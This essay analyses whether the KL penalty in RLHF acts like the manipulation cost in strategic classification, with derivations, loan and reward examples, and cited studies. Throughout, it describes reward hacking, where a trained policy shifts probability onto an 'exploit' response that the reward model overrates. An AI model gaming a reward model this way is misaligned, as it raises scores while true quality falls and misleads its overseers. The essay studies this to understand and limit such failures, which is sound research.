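# KL divergence from a reference policy as a manipulation cost in reward-model optimization

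## How strategic classification and reward-model training are set up

Strategic classification studies people who change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision from a classifier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to maximize its score from a learned model of human preferences, minus a penalty for how far its output distribution has moved from that of a fixed starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two distributions, multiplied by a coefficient. The question is whether this penalty plays the same role as the manipulation cost in strategic classification.

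Strategic classification and reward-model training both developed around Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Both include a cost term that discourages pursuing the measure. How closely they resemble each other depends on who moves, where they start, and what determines the cost.

### The classifier and the applicant

The founding example comes from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, so a model trained on past pupils would give the number weight. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the weight can fill an attic with unread ones. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this into a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury is the designer. She knows how features are distributed in the population and which true label h(x) goes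 with each set of features x, and she publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. Contestant sees f and may replace x with some other x'. The replacement costs c(x, x'), and Contestant's best response is the x' that maximizes

f(x') − c(x, x').

Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is worth 2. If staying put has zero cost, an accepted person stays put. A rejected person finds the lowest-cost x' that f accepts and moves there only if the cost is strictly less than 2.

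Suppose a bank approves loans for anyone with a declared balance of at least 10 (in thousands). An applicant's payoff is 1 if approved and −1 if rejected, and raising the declared balance costs 0.5 per thousand, in the same units as the payoff. An applicant with 7 needs three thousand more, which costs 1.5. This gives a net payoff of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is better than −1, so the applicant raises the balance. An applicant with 5 would incur a cost of 2.5 and end at −1.5, so this applicant leaves the balance unchanged.

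Jury, the designer, anticipates this response. Her payoff is the probability that f(x') equals h(x), so she wants the decision on the altered features to match the label of the original ones. Suppose the customers who repay are exactly those whose unaltered savings exceed 10. A threshold of 10 then accepts everyone who started above 6. If the bank raises the threshold to 14, only those who started above 10 find it worthwhile to reach it, and the errors disappear. However, a sound applicant with 11 must now incur a manipulation cost of 1.5 to get a loan he deserved anyway. The higher threshold also works only because the bank knows that the manipulation cost is 0.5 per unit of savings. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds to what it sees.

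### Forms of the manipulation cost

The loan example uses the simplest cost in the literature, a weighted sum. Each feature has a price per unit of increase and can fall for free, and the total is the weighted sum of the changes, or zero if that sum is negative. It belongs to a wider class that Hardt and colleagues call separable:

c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}.

In the most common case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, and the cost of a move is the difference between that function's values at the new and old states. A household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. Separability makes the designer's problem easy because Jury need only consider rules that accept everyone above some value of c₂, and she can find a nearly optimal threshold from labeled examples. For general costs, including ordinary distances, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the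 Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which restates the game in the same terms, therefore also studies the weaker goal of finding a locally optimal classifier.

Separable costs are convenient but less realistic. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under a separable cost, moving between any two points has zero cost in at least one direction. The paper instead uses costs derived from semi-norms, which are measures of length that may assign zero to some changes.

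Quadratic costs are the other standard choice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, gives the usual reason, which is that a second job can raise an income a little, but large increases soon become infeasible. At 0.125 per squared thousand, the applicant with 7 incurs a cost of 1.125 and the applicant with 5 would incur 3.125. Both decide as before, though the first thousand now costs 0.125 and the fourth 0.875. Features that nobody can change, such as a date of birth, get an infinite cost.

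Some papers put an explicit weight λ on the cost. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) writes the applicant's objective as f(x') − λc(x, x'), where c is usually a Mahalanobis distance, which rescales features by their spread and correlation. λ has the same position in this objective as the KL coefficient has in RLHF. In all of these forms, though, c compares two points, the features one person starts with and the features that person ends up with.

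### Training a policy against a reward model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer prompts, usually after supervised training on demonstrations. A policy is such a model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference policy, ρ, and train a second copy, π. From here on, x denotes the prompt instead of a set of features, and y denotes the response.

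The first step is to collect comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach a model a cheerful or descriptive style, while they used 60,000 for summarization. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had labelers pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and published nearly 65,000 comparisons. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each pair in a ranking counted as a comparison.

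Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r(x, y). Training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gap between two scores thus stands for the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Only gaps enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and developers fix it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores until the human-written summaries averaged zero.

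The last step is policy optimization. The algorithm draws a prompt, samples a response from π, scores it, and adjusts π so that high-scoring responses become likelier. All three projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small. Averaged over prompts, the quantity to maximize is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ), with KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

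where the sum runs over all responses y. KL divergence, or KL distance, is therefore the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the log of how much likelier each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the penalty coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of reward.

Suppose there are two possible responses, A and B. ρ gives each a probability of one half, the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and β is 0.5. Shifting π to 90% A raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. The KL distance is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of 0.18, which leaves a net value of 0.72. At 100% A, the distance is 0.69 nats and the penalty is 0.35, so the net value drops to 0.65. The optimal π therefore gives A a probability below 1, whereas the loan applicant either moves or does not. The next section covers the general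 solution, which reweights every response by its reward.

In practice the charge arrives in small pieces. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for the whole response is a sum over tokens:

log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens) − log ρ(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually subtract β times this difference at each token and add the reward model's score once, at the end. If π doubles the probability that ρ gave to each of three tokens, those tokens add 3 × 0.693 = 2.08 nats, and with β at 0.1 the reward falls by 0.21. A token that π makes less likely than ρ did contributes a negative term, which raises the reward. The total for a single response can therefore be negative, although the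 average over the policy's responses cannot. In Hardt and colleagues' game, no single move has a negative cost.

If ρ gives a response probability zero, the KL divergence is infinite for any π that gives it positive probability, so the response is ruled out, just as a birth date cannot be changed. For language models this limit is theoretical, because their output layer assigns every token some positive probability, which makes the manipulation cost of every response finite.

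Developers can also set a target KL distance and adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, which made them hard to compare. Their controller raised β when the KL distance was above the target and lowered it when the distance was below, by at most 2% per update. A KL budget K expresses the same idea as a constraint by setting an upper limit on KL distance.

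Only some of the reasons these three teams gave for using the penalty concern gaming. Stiennon and colleagues say it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, since labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The InstructGPT paper is the most direct, saying that the penalty is there to mitigate overoptimization, the range of training in which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

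Whoever trains the policy also chooses the reference policy from which KL is measured. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in rounds and measures KL from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, which in effect weakens the penalty. In strategic classification, by contrast, a loan applicant cannot choose the initial features x from which the manipulation cost is measured.

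### Proxy reward, gold reward and gaming

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, which is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. The InstructGPT team's reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose judgments they weren't trained on about 70% of the time. Researchers need a second measure to see how optimization affects actual quality, and collecting new human judgments at every stage of training is expensive.

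In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy and measured the gold reward during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters supplying preferences to proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Gold reward is true quality only by stipulation. A gold model has blind spots of its own, and a proxy trained on its labels may share them in a way that a proxy trained on people's choices would not share people's blind spots.

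Gaming is a change that raises the score without raising true quality, while genuine improvement raises the score by raising true quality. Real changes often mix the two. The summarization models of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, which labelers liked. With length held constant, the models' advantage over human-written summaries shrank by about 5%, but labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Even the part due to length is hard to classify, because a longer summary may cover more. The earlier summarizers of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, but it may also have pleased labelers who treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

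The two set-ups differ in whether a change can be a real improvement. In the basic strategic classification model, the true label is determined by the applicant's original features and stays fixed whatever the applicant does, so every change is gaming. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this assumption would be hard to drop for loans, since finding out whether an applicant's changes lowered the risk of default could take years. In RLHF, the new response is valued for its own quality, so training is worthwhile only if some changes are improvements. A manipulation cost that prevented every change would therefore be ideal for Jury, while a KL penalty that did so would make training pointless.

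### Leader and follower

The table sets the elements of the two games side by side.

| | Strategic classification | Reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The designer, who publishes a classifier f | The designer, who fixes the reward model and β |
| Follower | Each person whom f will judge | The optimizer that trains the policy |
| What changes | One person's features, from x to x' | The probabilities of all responses, from ρ to π |
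| Benefit | f(x'), either +1 or −1 | Average proxy reward, E[r] |
| Cost | c(x, x') | β KL(π ‖ ρ) |
| Who knows the cost | Both players in the basic model; some later work lets the designer be unsure | The designer, who sets β and can compute each response's log ratio from the two models |

The right-hand column follows *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. In its worked example on human feedback, the leader is whoever chooses the reward model and sets β. The follower, which moves second, is the optimizer that trains the policy, and its best response is the policy that maximizes E[r] − β KL(π ‖ ρ). Reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, is then to be expected. Garrido-Merchán compares it to a contractor making the most of a badly written contract, and describes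 β as a commitment device that limits how far the follower can move from the reference policy ρ. The example assigns these roles but proves no theorem about them, so it leaves open whether the limit restricts gaming more than improvement.

The mapping idealizes both followers by assuming that they reach their best response. In simulations by Lv and colleagues on a standard income dataset, a classifier built for perfectly rational applicants was right 78.5% of the time when the applicants behaved that way, and 72.4% when they had the biases that psychologists find in real people. In RLHF, the runs that ended at different KL distances under the same β cannot all have reached the best response, because the objective has only one maximizer.

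The leader's role differs between the two settings. In strategic classification, Jury chooses f anticipating the response. Ordinary reward modeling fits r to comparisons among responses from existing policies, then optimizes a policy against it. This is close to what Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) call the naive approach in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, where the designer trains on unaltered data and deploys on altered data. In an ordinary RLHF run, the designer anticipates the policy's response mostly through the choice of β, if at all. The designer can instead keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, and 71% of the time labelers preferred the resulting Reddit summaries to those produced with a reward model trained only once. Retraining made no difference on the style tasks.

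*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reverses the roles for repeated retraining of this kind. The policy leads because its responses become the next round's training data, and the reward model follows by fitting them.

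## The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty

If responses A and B start out equally likely, A scores 1, B scores 0 and β is 0.5, the best policy gives A a probability of 88%. The formula behind this number works for any number of responses and any rewards. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the formula from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

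### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose a probability π(y) for every response y, with the probabilities summing to one, so as to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / ρ(y)].

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes the usual route, a Lagrange multiplier μ that enforces the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

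r(y) − β log[π(y) / ρ(y)] − β + μ = 0.

Since β and μ are the same for every response, the reward minus β times the log ratio must also come out the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability toward the first would raise the objective. Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

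This policy is an exponential tilting of the reference policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy.

A zero derivative does not yet prove a maximum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) closes the gap by rewriting the objective. Substituting the formula for π* shows that, for any policy π at all,

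E[r] − β KL(π ‖ ρ) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only maximizer, and its value is β log Z, which equals β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)]. Any other policy falls short of that value by β times its KL divergence from π*.

The formula also runs backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

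r(y) = β log[π*(y) / ρ(y)] + β log Z.

Z is hard to estimate because it sums over every possible response, but it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a policy directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model. The equation also matters for the cost analogy because it implies that, at the optimum, every response to a given prompt has the same reward, β log Z, after subtracting the penalty for making it more likely than under the reference policy.

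Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z again and leaves the odds:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that the odds between two responses grow exponentially with the gap in their rewards, so at a low β such as 0.001 a single response can take nearly all the probability. It also shows that two responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds at any β. A correct answer that the reference policy rarely gives therefore stays rare relative to an equally rewarded common one. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to locate reward hacking in image generators. When the proxy reward ranks two images in the wrong order, the optimal policy shifts the odds toward the worse one.

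### The price of a single response

Suppose a policy gives all its probability to one response y. The KL sum then has a single term, log[1/ρ(y)], so the distance is

−log ρ(y).

In information theory, this quantity is the surprisal of y. A response that the reference policy gives 90% of the time has a surprisal of 0.105 nats, and one that it gives 1% of the time has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. The loan applicant's cost depended on how far the new balance was from the old one. Here there is no old response to measure from, so the cost depends only on the new response's probability under the reference policy, and two responses with the same probability have the same cost whatever they contain.

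Surprisals add up over tokens. A response of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half, has a total surprisal of 69 nats. The equivalent amount of reward depends on β, which is small in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports tests in which human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. At 0.02, the penalty for 69 nats is 1.4 units of reward.

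Shifting only some of the probability to a response produces a much smaller KL divergence. Raising a response from 1% to 2%, while scaling the others down evenly, produces a divergence of about 0.004 nats. Raising it from 1% to 50% produces 1.6 nats, and raising it to 100% produces 4.6. The rate at which the divergence increases with the response's probability starts at zero and grows without limit as that probability approaches 100%. So whenever rewards differ, the optimal policy differs at least slightly from the reference policy, but it never puts all its probability on one response.

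### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt the reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, a better answer with probability 0.09, and an exploit with probability 0.01. The exploit is a bad response that the reward model overrates. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Before training, the average proxy reward is 0.12 and the average gold reward is 0.08.

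At β = 1, multiplying the three reference probabilities by 1, e and e³ gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201, which sum to 1.346. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 67%, 18% and 15%. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of β.

| β | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Average proxy | Average gold | KL (nats) | Proxy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.12 |
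| 2 | 0.823 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.26 | 0.095 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.63 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.28 | −0.602 | 2.84 | 0.86 |

At β = 2, training helps. The exploit becomes four times as likely, but it started so low that it gains only 3 percentage points, while the better answer gains almost 5. At β = 1, the exploit has gained 14 points and the better answer 9, and average gold reward has dropped to 0.033, below its starting value of 0.08. At β = 0.5, the policy gives the exploit nearly three times out of four, and the quantity that training maximizes, shown in the last column, is at its highest.

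Gold reward peaks at about 0.095 near β = 2.2. Below β = 1.3, it is lower than under the reference policy. Below β = 0.91, the exploit becomes more likely than the better answer and gold reward is negative. The numbers are invented, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in trained models.

As β falls, a response gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's current average. The better answer has a proxy reward of 1, so it and the exploit both become more likely until β reaches about 0.79, where the exploit has raised the average proxy reward to 1. Below that, the better answer becomes less likely too, and only the exploit keeps gaining probability.

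The reward model's error causes the harm here, and the penalty only limits it. If training used the gold rewards instead, at β = 1, the same formula would assign a probability of 21% to the better answer and 0.3% to the exploit. The average gold reward would be 0.21, at a KL distance of only 0.07 nats.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a stripped-down version of the same problem. Their reference model gives bad outputs with a small total probability ε, and a judge overrates them by a margin γ above the good output. Written with β as a price (their β is its inverse), the bad outputs become more likely than the good one once β drops below

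γ / log[(1 − ε)/ε].

The judge's average squared error on the reference model's samples is proportional to ε, so the judge looks accurate on typical outputs until optimization finds the rare ones. The same calculation for the exploit and the ordinary answer, whose reference odds are 90 to 1, gives 3 / log 90, or about 0.67.

### A price per nat or a budget

Penalizing KL distance at β per nat and capping it at K nats lead to the same set of policies. Dymetman proves that the tilted policy has the smallest KL distance from the reference of any policy with the same average reward. So the best policy within the limit is also a tilted policy, with β set so that its KL distance equals K. In the example, a limit of 0.33 nats corresponds to β = 1, and a limit of 2.84 nats corresponds to β = 0.5. Above 4.61 nats the limit has no effect, because 4.61 nats is enough for the policy to give the exploit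 every time.

β is then the exchange rate at the margin, the extra average reward that one more nat would bring. Going from 0.33 to 2.84 nats raises the average proxy reward by 1.65, or 0.66 per nat, which lies between the two prices as it should.

Ziegler and colleagues could draw this frontier for a real language model because one of their experiments used a known sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. They used sampling to estimate the best possible reward at each KL distance and plotted their training runs against it. Policies farther from the reference could score higher, but their text was less natural.

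Rescaling the reward changes the optimal policy under a fixed KL penalty but not under a fixed KL limit. If every proxy reward in the example doubled, a policy trained at β = 1 would behave as though β were 0.5, and the probability of the exploit would rise from 15% to 72%. With a limit of 0.33 nats, the policy would stay the same. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the reward is also fixed. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it by normalizing their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's samples had mean 0 and variance 1.

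A manipulation cost in strategic classification depends on units in the same way, since doubling the value of a loan has the same effect on applicants as halving the cost of reaching the threshold.

### Gradual and all-or-nothing responses

In the loan example, approval is worth 2 to the applicant who is five thousand short of the threshold. She stays put if each thousand costs 0.41 and goes all the way to the threshold if it costs 0.39, but no cost makes her go halfway. The policy in the table, by contrast, changes a little with every change in β.

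A policy shifts gradually where an applicant jumps, partly because their benefits differ. An applicant gains nothing by getting halfway to the threshold, whereas a policy that moves half as much probability onto a high-scoring response gets half the extra reward. The policy also shifts gradually because, under KL, each further unit of probability moved adds a larger penalty than the last. If the penalty were proportional to the amount moved, the policy would jump too, moving all the probability once the reward gained per unit exceeded the penalty per unit.

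If the policy must commit to one response, the jump returns. Its reward minus the KL penalty would be −0.105β for the ordinary answer, 1 − 2.41β for the better one and 3 − 4.61β for the exploit. The ordinary answer scores highest when β is above 0.67, the exploit scores highest when β is below 0.67, and the better answer never does. The tilted policy changes smoothly through β = 0.67, where it gives the ordinary answer and the exploit 41% probability each and the better answer 18%.

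*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reinforcement learning with a checker that sometimes marks wrong answers as right, and tracks the total probability of bad answers during training. Without a penalty, that probability goes to either 0 or 1. With a KL penalty computed over the two classes, good and bad, it converges to a unique value between 0 and 1 for any positive β, though that value can be very close to 1 when β is small.

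Real applicants do not jump as cleanly as the theory predicts. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that if applicants were all perfectly informed and rational, their scores would spike at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. Credit scores from 2003 show neither, even though lenders commonly used 620 as a cutoff for prime-rate loans. In a field experiment in Kenya, people who knew the exact coefficients of a scoring rule mostly changed their behavior in the right direction, but their responses varied widely. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, because teachers were raising scores that fell just short, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms. Letting manipulation costs vary between people in the model does not solve the problem, because the applicants who move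 still move to the threshold.

Their alternative is the noisy response model. Each agent sees the decision rule with a normally distributed random error of standard deviation σ and responds optimally to what she sees. Suppose the loan threshold is 10, each thousand costs 0.5, and σ is one thousand. Applicants who start with 7 move if they think the threshold is below 11, and about 84% of them do. But half of those who start with 7 think it is below 10 and stop too soon. Among applicants who start with 5, 16% now move, where none did before, and all of them fall short. As σ shrinks to zero, the all-or-nothing pattern returns. Under mild assumptions, the designer's best threshold is at least as high under perfect rationality as under any other response model in a broad class, so perfect rationality makes deserving applicants bear the highest cost to be accepted.

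β has a similar smoothing effect, and a standard result on random choice makes the connection exact. Let an agent score each response by its proxy reward, minus β times its surprisal, plus a random error of scale β. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail) and the agent takes the response with the highest total, the probability of taking y is precisely π*(y). The tilted policy is thus indistinguishable from a crowd of agents who each commit to a single response, pay for its improbability and misjudge the payoffs slightly.

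This supports the cost analogy, except that in RLHF β sets both the cost of moving and the size of the error. These are separate numbers in the loan model, so applicants can face low costs and still aim badly. Lowering β reduces the penalty on the exploit and also makes the choice among responses less random, which is why the exploit's share rises so steeply as β falls from 1 to 0.5. The policy's objective also rewards it for spreading its probability, whereas an applicant who stops at 9 has made a mistake.

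### Bayesian updating instead of a fee

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, without any notion of cost. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior. Training then searches for the network closest to that posterior, an approach called variational inference.

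The likelihood is a probability only if rewards don't exceed zero. Subtracting 3 from every proxy reward in the example ensures this without changing the policy. At β = 1, the likelihoods are then 5% for the ordinary answer, 14% for the better answer and 100% for the exploit. If an examiner accepted responses from the reference policy at these rates, it would take about 15 draws to get each accepted response. The accepted responses would be 67% ordinary, 18% better and 15% exploits, as in the table, even though this procedure applies no penalty.

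Korbak and colleagues prefer this view because, without the penalty, maximizing reward puts all the probability on the top-scoring response. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since a language model should produce a range of outputs. They add that maximizing reward without a KL term degrades the text, while methods outside reinforcement learning that match a target distribution work well. They credit the matching for the good results. This view also distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one.

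This is compatible with treating the penalty as a cost, as far as the trained policy's behavior is concerned. The identity in the derivation shows that reward minus penalty and closeness to the posterior differ only by a constant and a factor of β, so they rank all policies in the same order, including those that training reaches before it converges. Measuring a policy therefore can't show which description is right. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's entire sequence of states.

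Of the two views, only the Bayesian one gives a reason for the penalty to be a KL divergence. A manipulation cost can be linear, quadratic or almost any other shape, but replacing KL with a different penalty would generally lead to a policy that is not the Bayesian posterior.

The Bayesian view of the KL penalty is less helpful for choosing its coefficient, β. Halving β squares every likelihood, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a weak one as treating the evidence almost as absolute truth. A natural value is β = 1, which multiplies the reference odds by the labeler's odds, because a reward model's score gaps are log odds. The coefficients of 0.01 to 0.02 that worked best for InstructGPT would count each judgment 50 to 100 times. That is hard to defend as inference, but easy to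 understand as a small penalty that a developer tuned for good results. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the Alignment Forum version of the argument, maintains that KL penalties "aren't a hack". Replies to the post dispute the premise that the reference policy should be treated as a prior. One commenter answers that staying close to the original distribution does feel like a hack, and that a developer who wants varied outputs should include variety in the reward. Another expects feedback on hard questions to remain unreliable and values closeness to existing text as protection against optimizing for bad feedback. This second defense is the one that matters for gaming, and it applies whether the penalty is called a hack or Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule does not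 itself protect against a false likelihood. The examiner who always accepts the exploit raises its probability from 1% to 15%, and that update is correct given what the examiner reported.

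## Who pays the cost and who sets it

In strategic classification, the person who changes her features bears the cost of changing them. The designer can try to learn that cost but does not choose it. In RLHF, the designer chooses β, the weight on the KL penalty, and it is less clear that anyone bears a cost. The two settings are most similar in models where agents bear their own cost in the form of a KL divergence.

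### KL as the agent's own cost

Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, model a population that reacts to an algorithm while the algorithm retrains on the population. They track p, the distribution of features across the whole population, instead of one applicant's move from x to x'. Departing from a fixed reference distribution p₀ costs the population

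α KL(p ‖ p₀),

where α is the price per nat. They explain this cost as the effort of manipulating features, such as the trouble a loan applicant takes to open or close credit cards.

The rest of the population's objective depends on the setting. Users of a recommender system want accurate recommendations, so in the aligned case the population minimizes the algorithm's average loss plus the KL cost. Applicants for credit may gain from the algorithm's mistakes, so in the competing case the population maximizes

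E[loss] − α KL(p ‖ p₀).

This is the RLHF objective with the algorithm's loss in place of the proxy reward. The population's best response to a fixed classifier is therefore an exponential tilting of p₀, if we leave out the optional term for people's influence on one another.

Under convexity assumptions on the loss, Conger and colleagues prove that a population and algorithm with aligned objectives approach a unique steady state exponentially fast. For competing objectives, they prove convergence in two extreme cases, where either the algorithm or the population instantly adopts its best response to the other. Both proofs require a strong enough KL cost. If p₀ is normal with variance s², then α/s² must exceed the maximum curvature of the loss with respect to the features, so that the cost of moving further rises faster than the gain.

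In their simulations of the competing case, with α at 0.1, a population with a single peak splits in two as some people cross the classifier's threshold. A model that followed only the average would miss this. The split also shows that the simulation doesn't meet the proofs' condition, because a KL cost that met it would keep a tilted normal distribution single-peaked. The system settled anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In another run, the classifier was fixed at a setting of 2.2, although 1.5 best fitted the initial data. It ended with a lower loss than a classifier that kept retraining, an advantage a leader can get by committing first.

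Game theorists arrived at a KL cost while trying to explain why people make mistakes. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, assume that a decision-maker needs effort to bring about the outcome she wants, and subtract the disutility of that effort, known as a control cost, from her payoff. They derive from axioms a control cost that yields the multinomial logit, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its scaled payoff. This cost is the KL divergence between the decision-maker's choice probabilities and a default in which every option is equally likely.

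*Costly decisions and sequential bargaining* (Costain, 2014) treats the effort as time. Choosing at random takes no time, and a more precise choice takes κ units of time per nat of KL divergence from the random one. If κ is ten seconds, picking the better of two options 90% of the time takes 3.7 seconds on average, and picking it every time takes 6.9. The default distribution need not be uniform and could represent a habit. The decision-maker bears the loss of time, because the payoff arrives later, the same seconds cannot go to another decision, and a rival may act first. In Costain's bargaining game, players take longer to agree when rejecting an offer requires making a counteroffer than when they can simply refuse. Nobody sets the exchange rate between payoff and nats, which depends on what the options are worth compared with waiting.

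*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) generalizes the idea, using relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) to measure the information processing that a decision requires. For small changes, a relative-entropy cost is almost the same as the quadratic costs used in strategic classification. In *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game* (2026), for example, players switch between states at random, and changing how often they switch has a relative-entropy cost. If the natural rate is 1, raising it to 1.1 costs 0.0048, against 0.005 under the quadratic formula, while doubling it costs 0.39 instead of 0.5.

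A KL divergence can thus be a valid cost to an agent, but in each of these models it represents something the agent has less of afterwards.

### Costs that the designer has to estimate

The bank in the loan example set its threshold at 14 because it knew that applicants paid 0.5 for each thousand they added to their balance. If they actually paid 0.4, they could afford to add five thousand instead of four, and the bank would accept everyone who started above 9, including people between 9 and 10 who will not repay. If half of all applicants started in that range, misjudging the cost by only 0.1 would lead the bank to wrongly accept that half.

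Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that the problem is general. They consider linear classifiers and costs that grow with the distance moved, where a matrix sets the relative cost of changing each feature. For any two such costs with different matrices, however similar, there is a distribution of applicants for which a perfect classifier exists under each cost, but any classifier that is perfect under the first cost does no better than chance under the second.

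That distribution is a worst case, built to exploit the particular error, so they also study a milder one in which the features of each class follow a normal distribution. There, misjudging the cost of the easiest features to change does the most damage, because applicants can change those features the most. In some of their calculations with many features, the additional error approaches one half even though every cost estimate is off by a tiny fraction. They propose specifying a set of plausible costs and training the classifier whose worst error across the set is lowest. The resulting guarantee holds only if the true cost is in the set.

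A designer who knows the costs can still misjudge people if costs differ between them and one rule must apply to everyone. Suppose that group A pays 0.5 per thousand and group B pays 1. The correct threshold would be 14 for group A and 12 for group B. If the bank compromises on 13 for both, it accepts members of A who started above 9 and members of B who started above 11. It then lends to some people in A who will default and turns away some in B who would have repaid.

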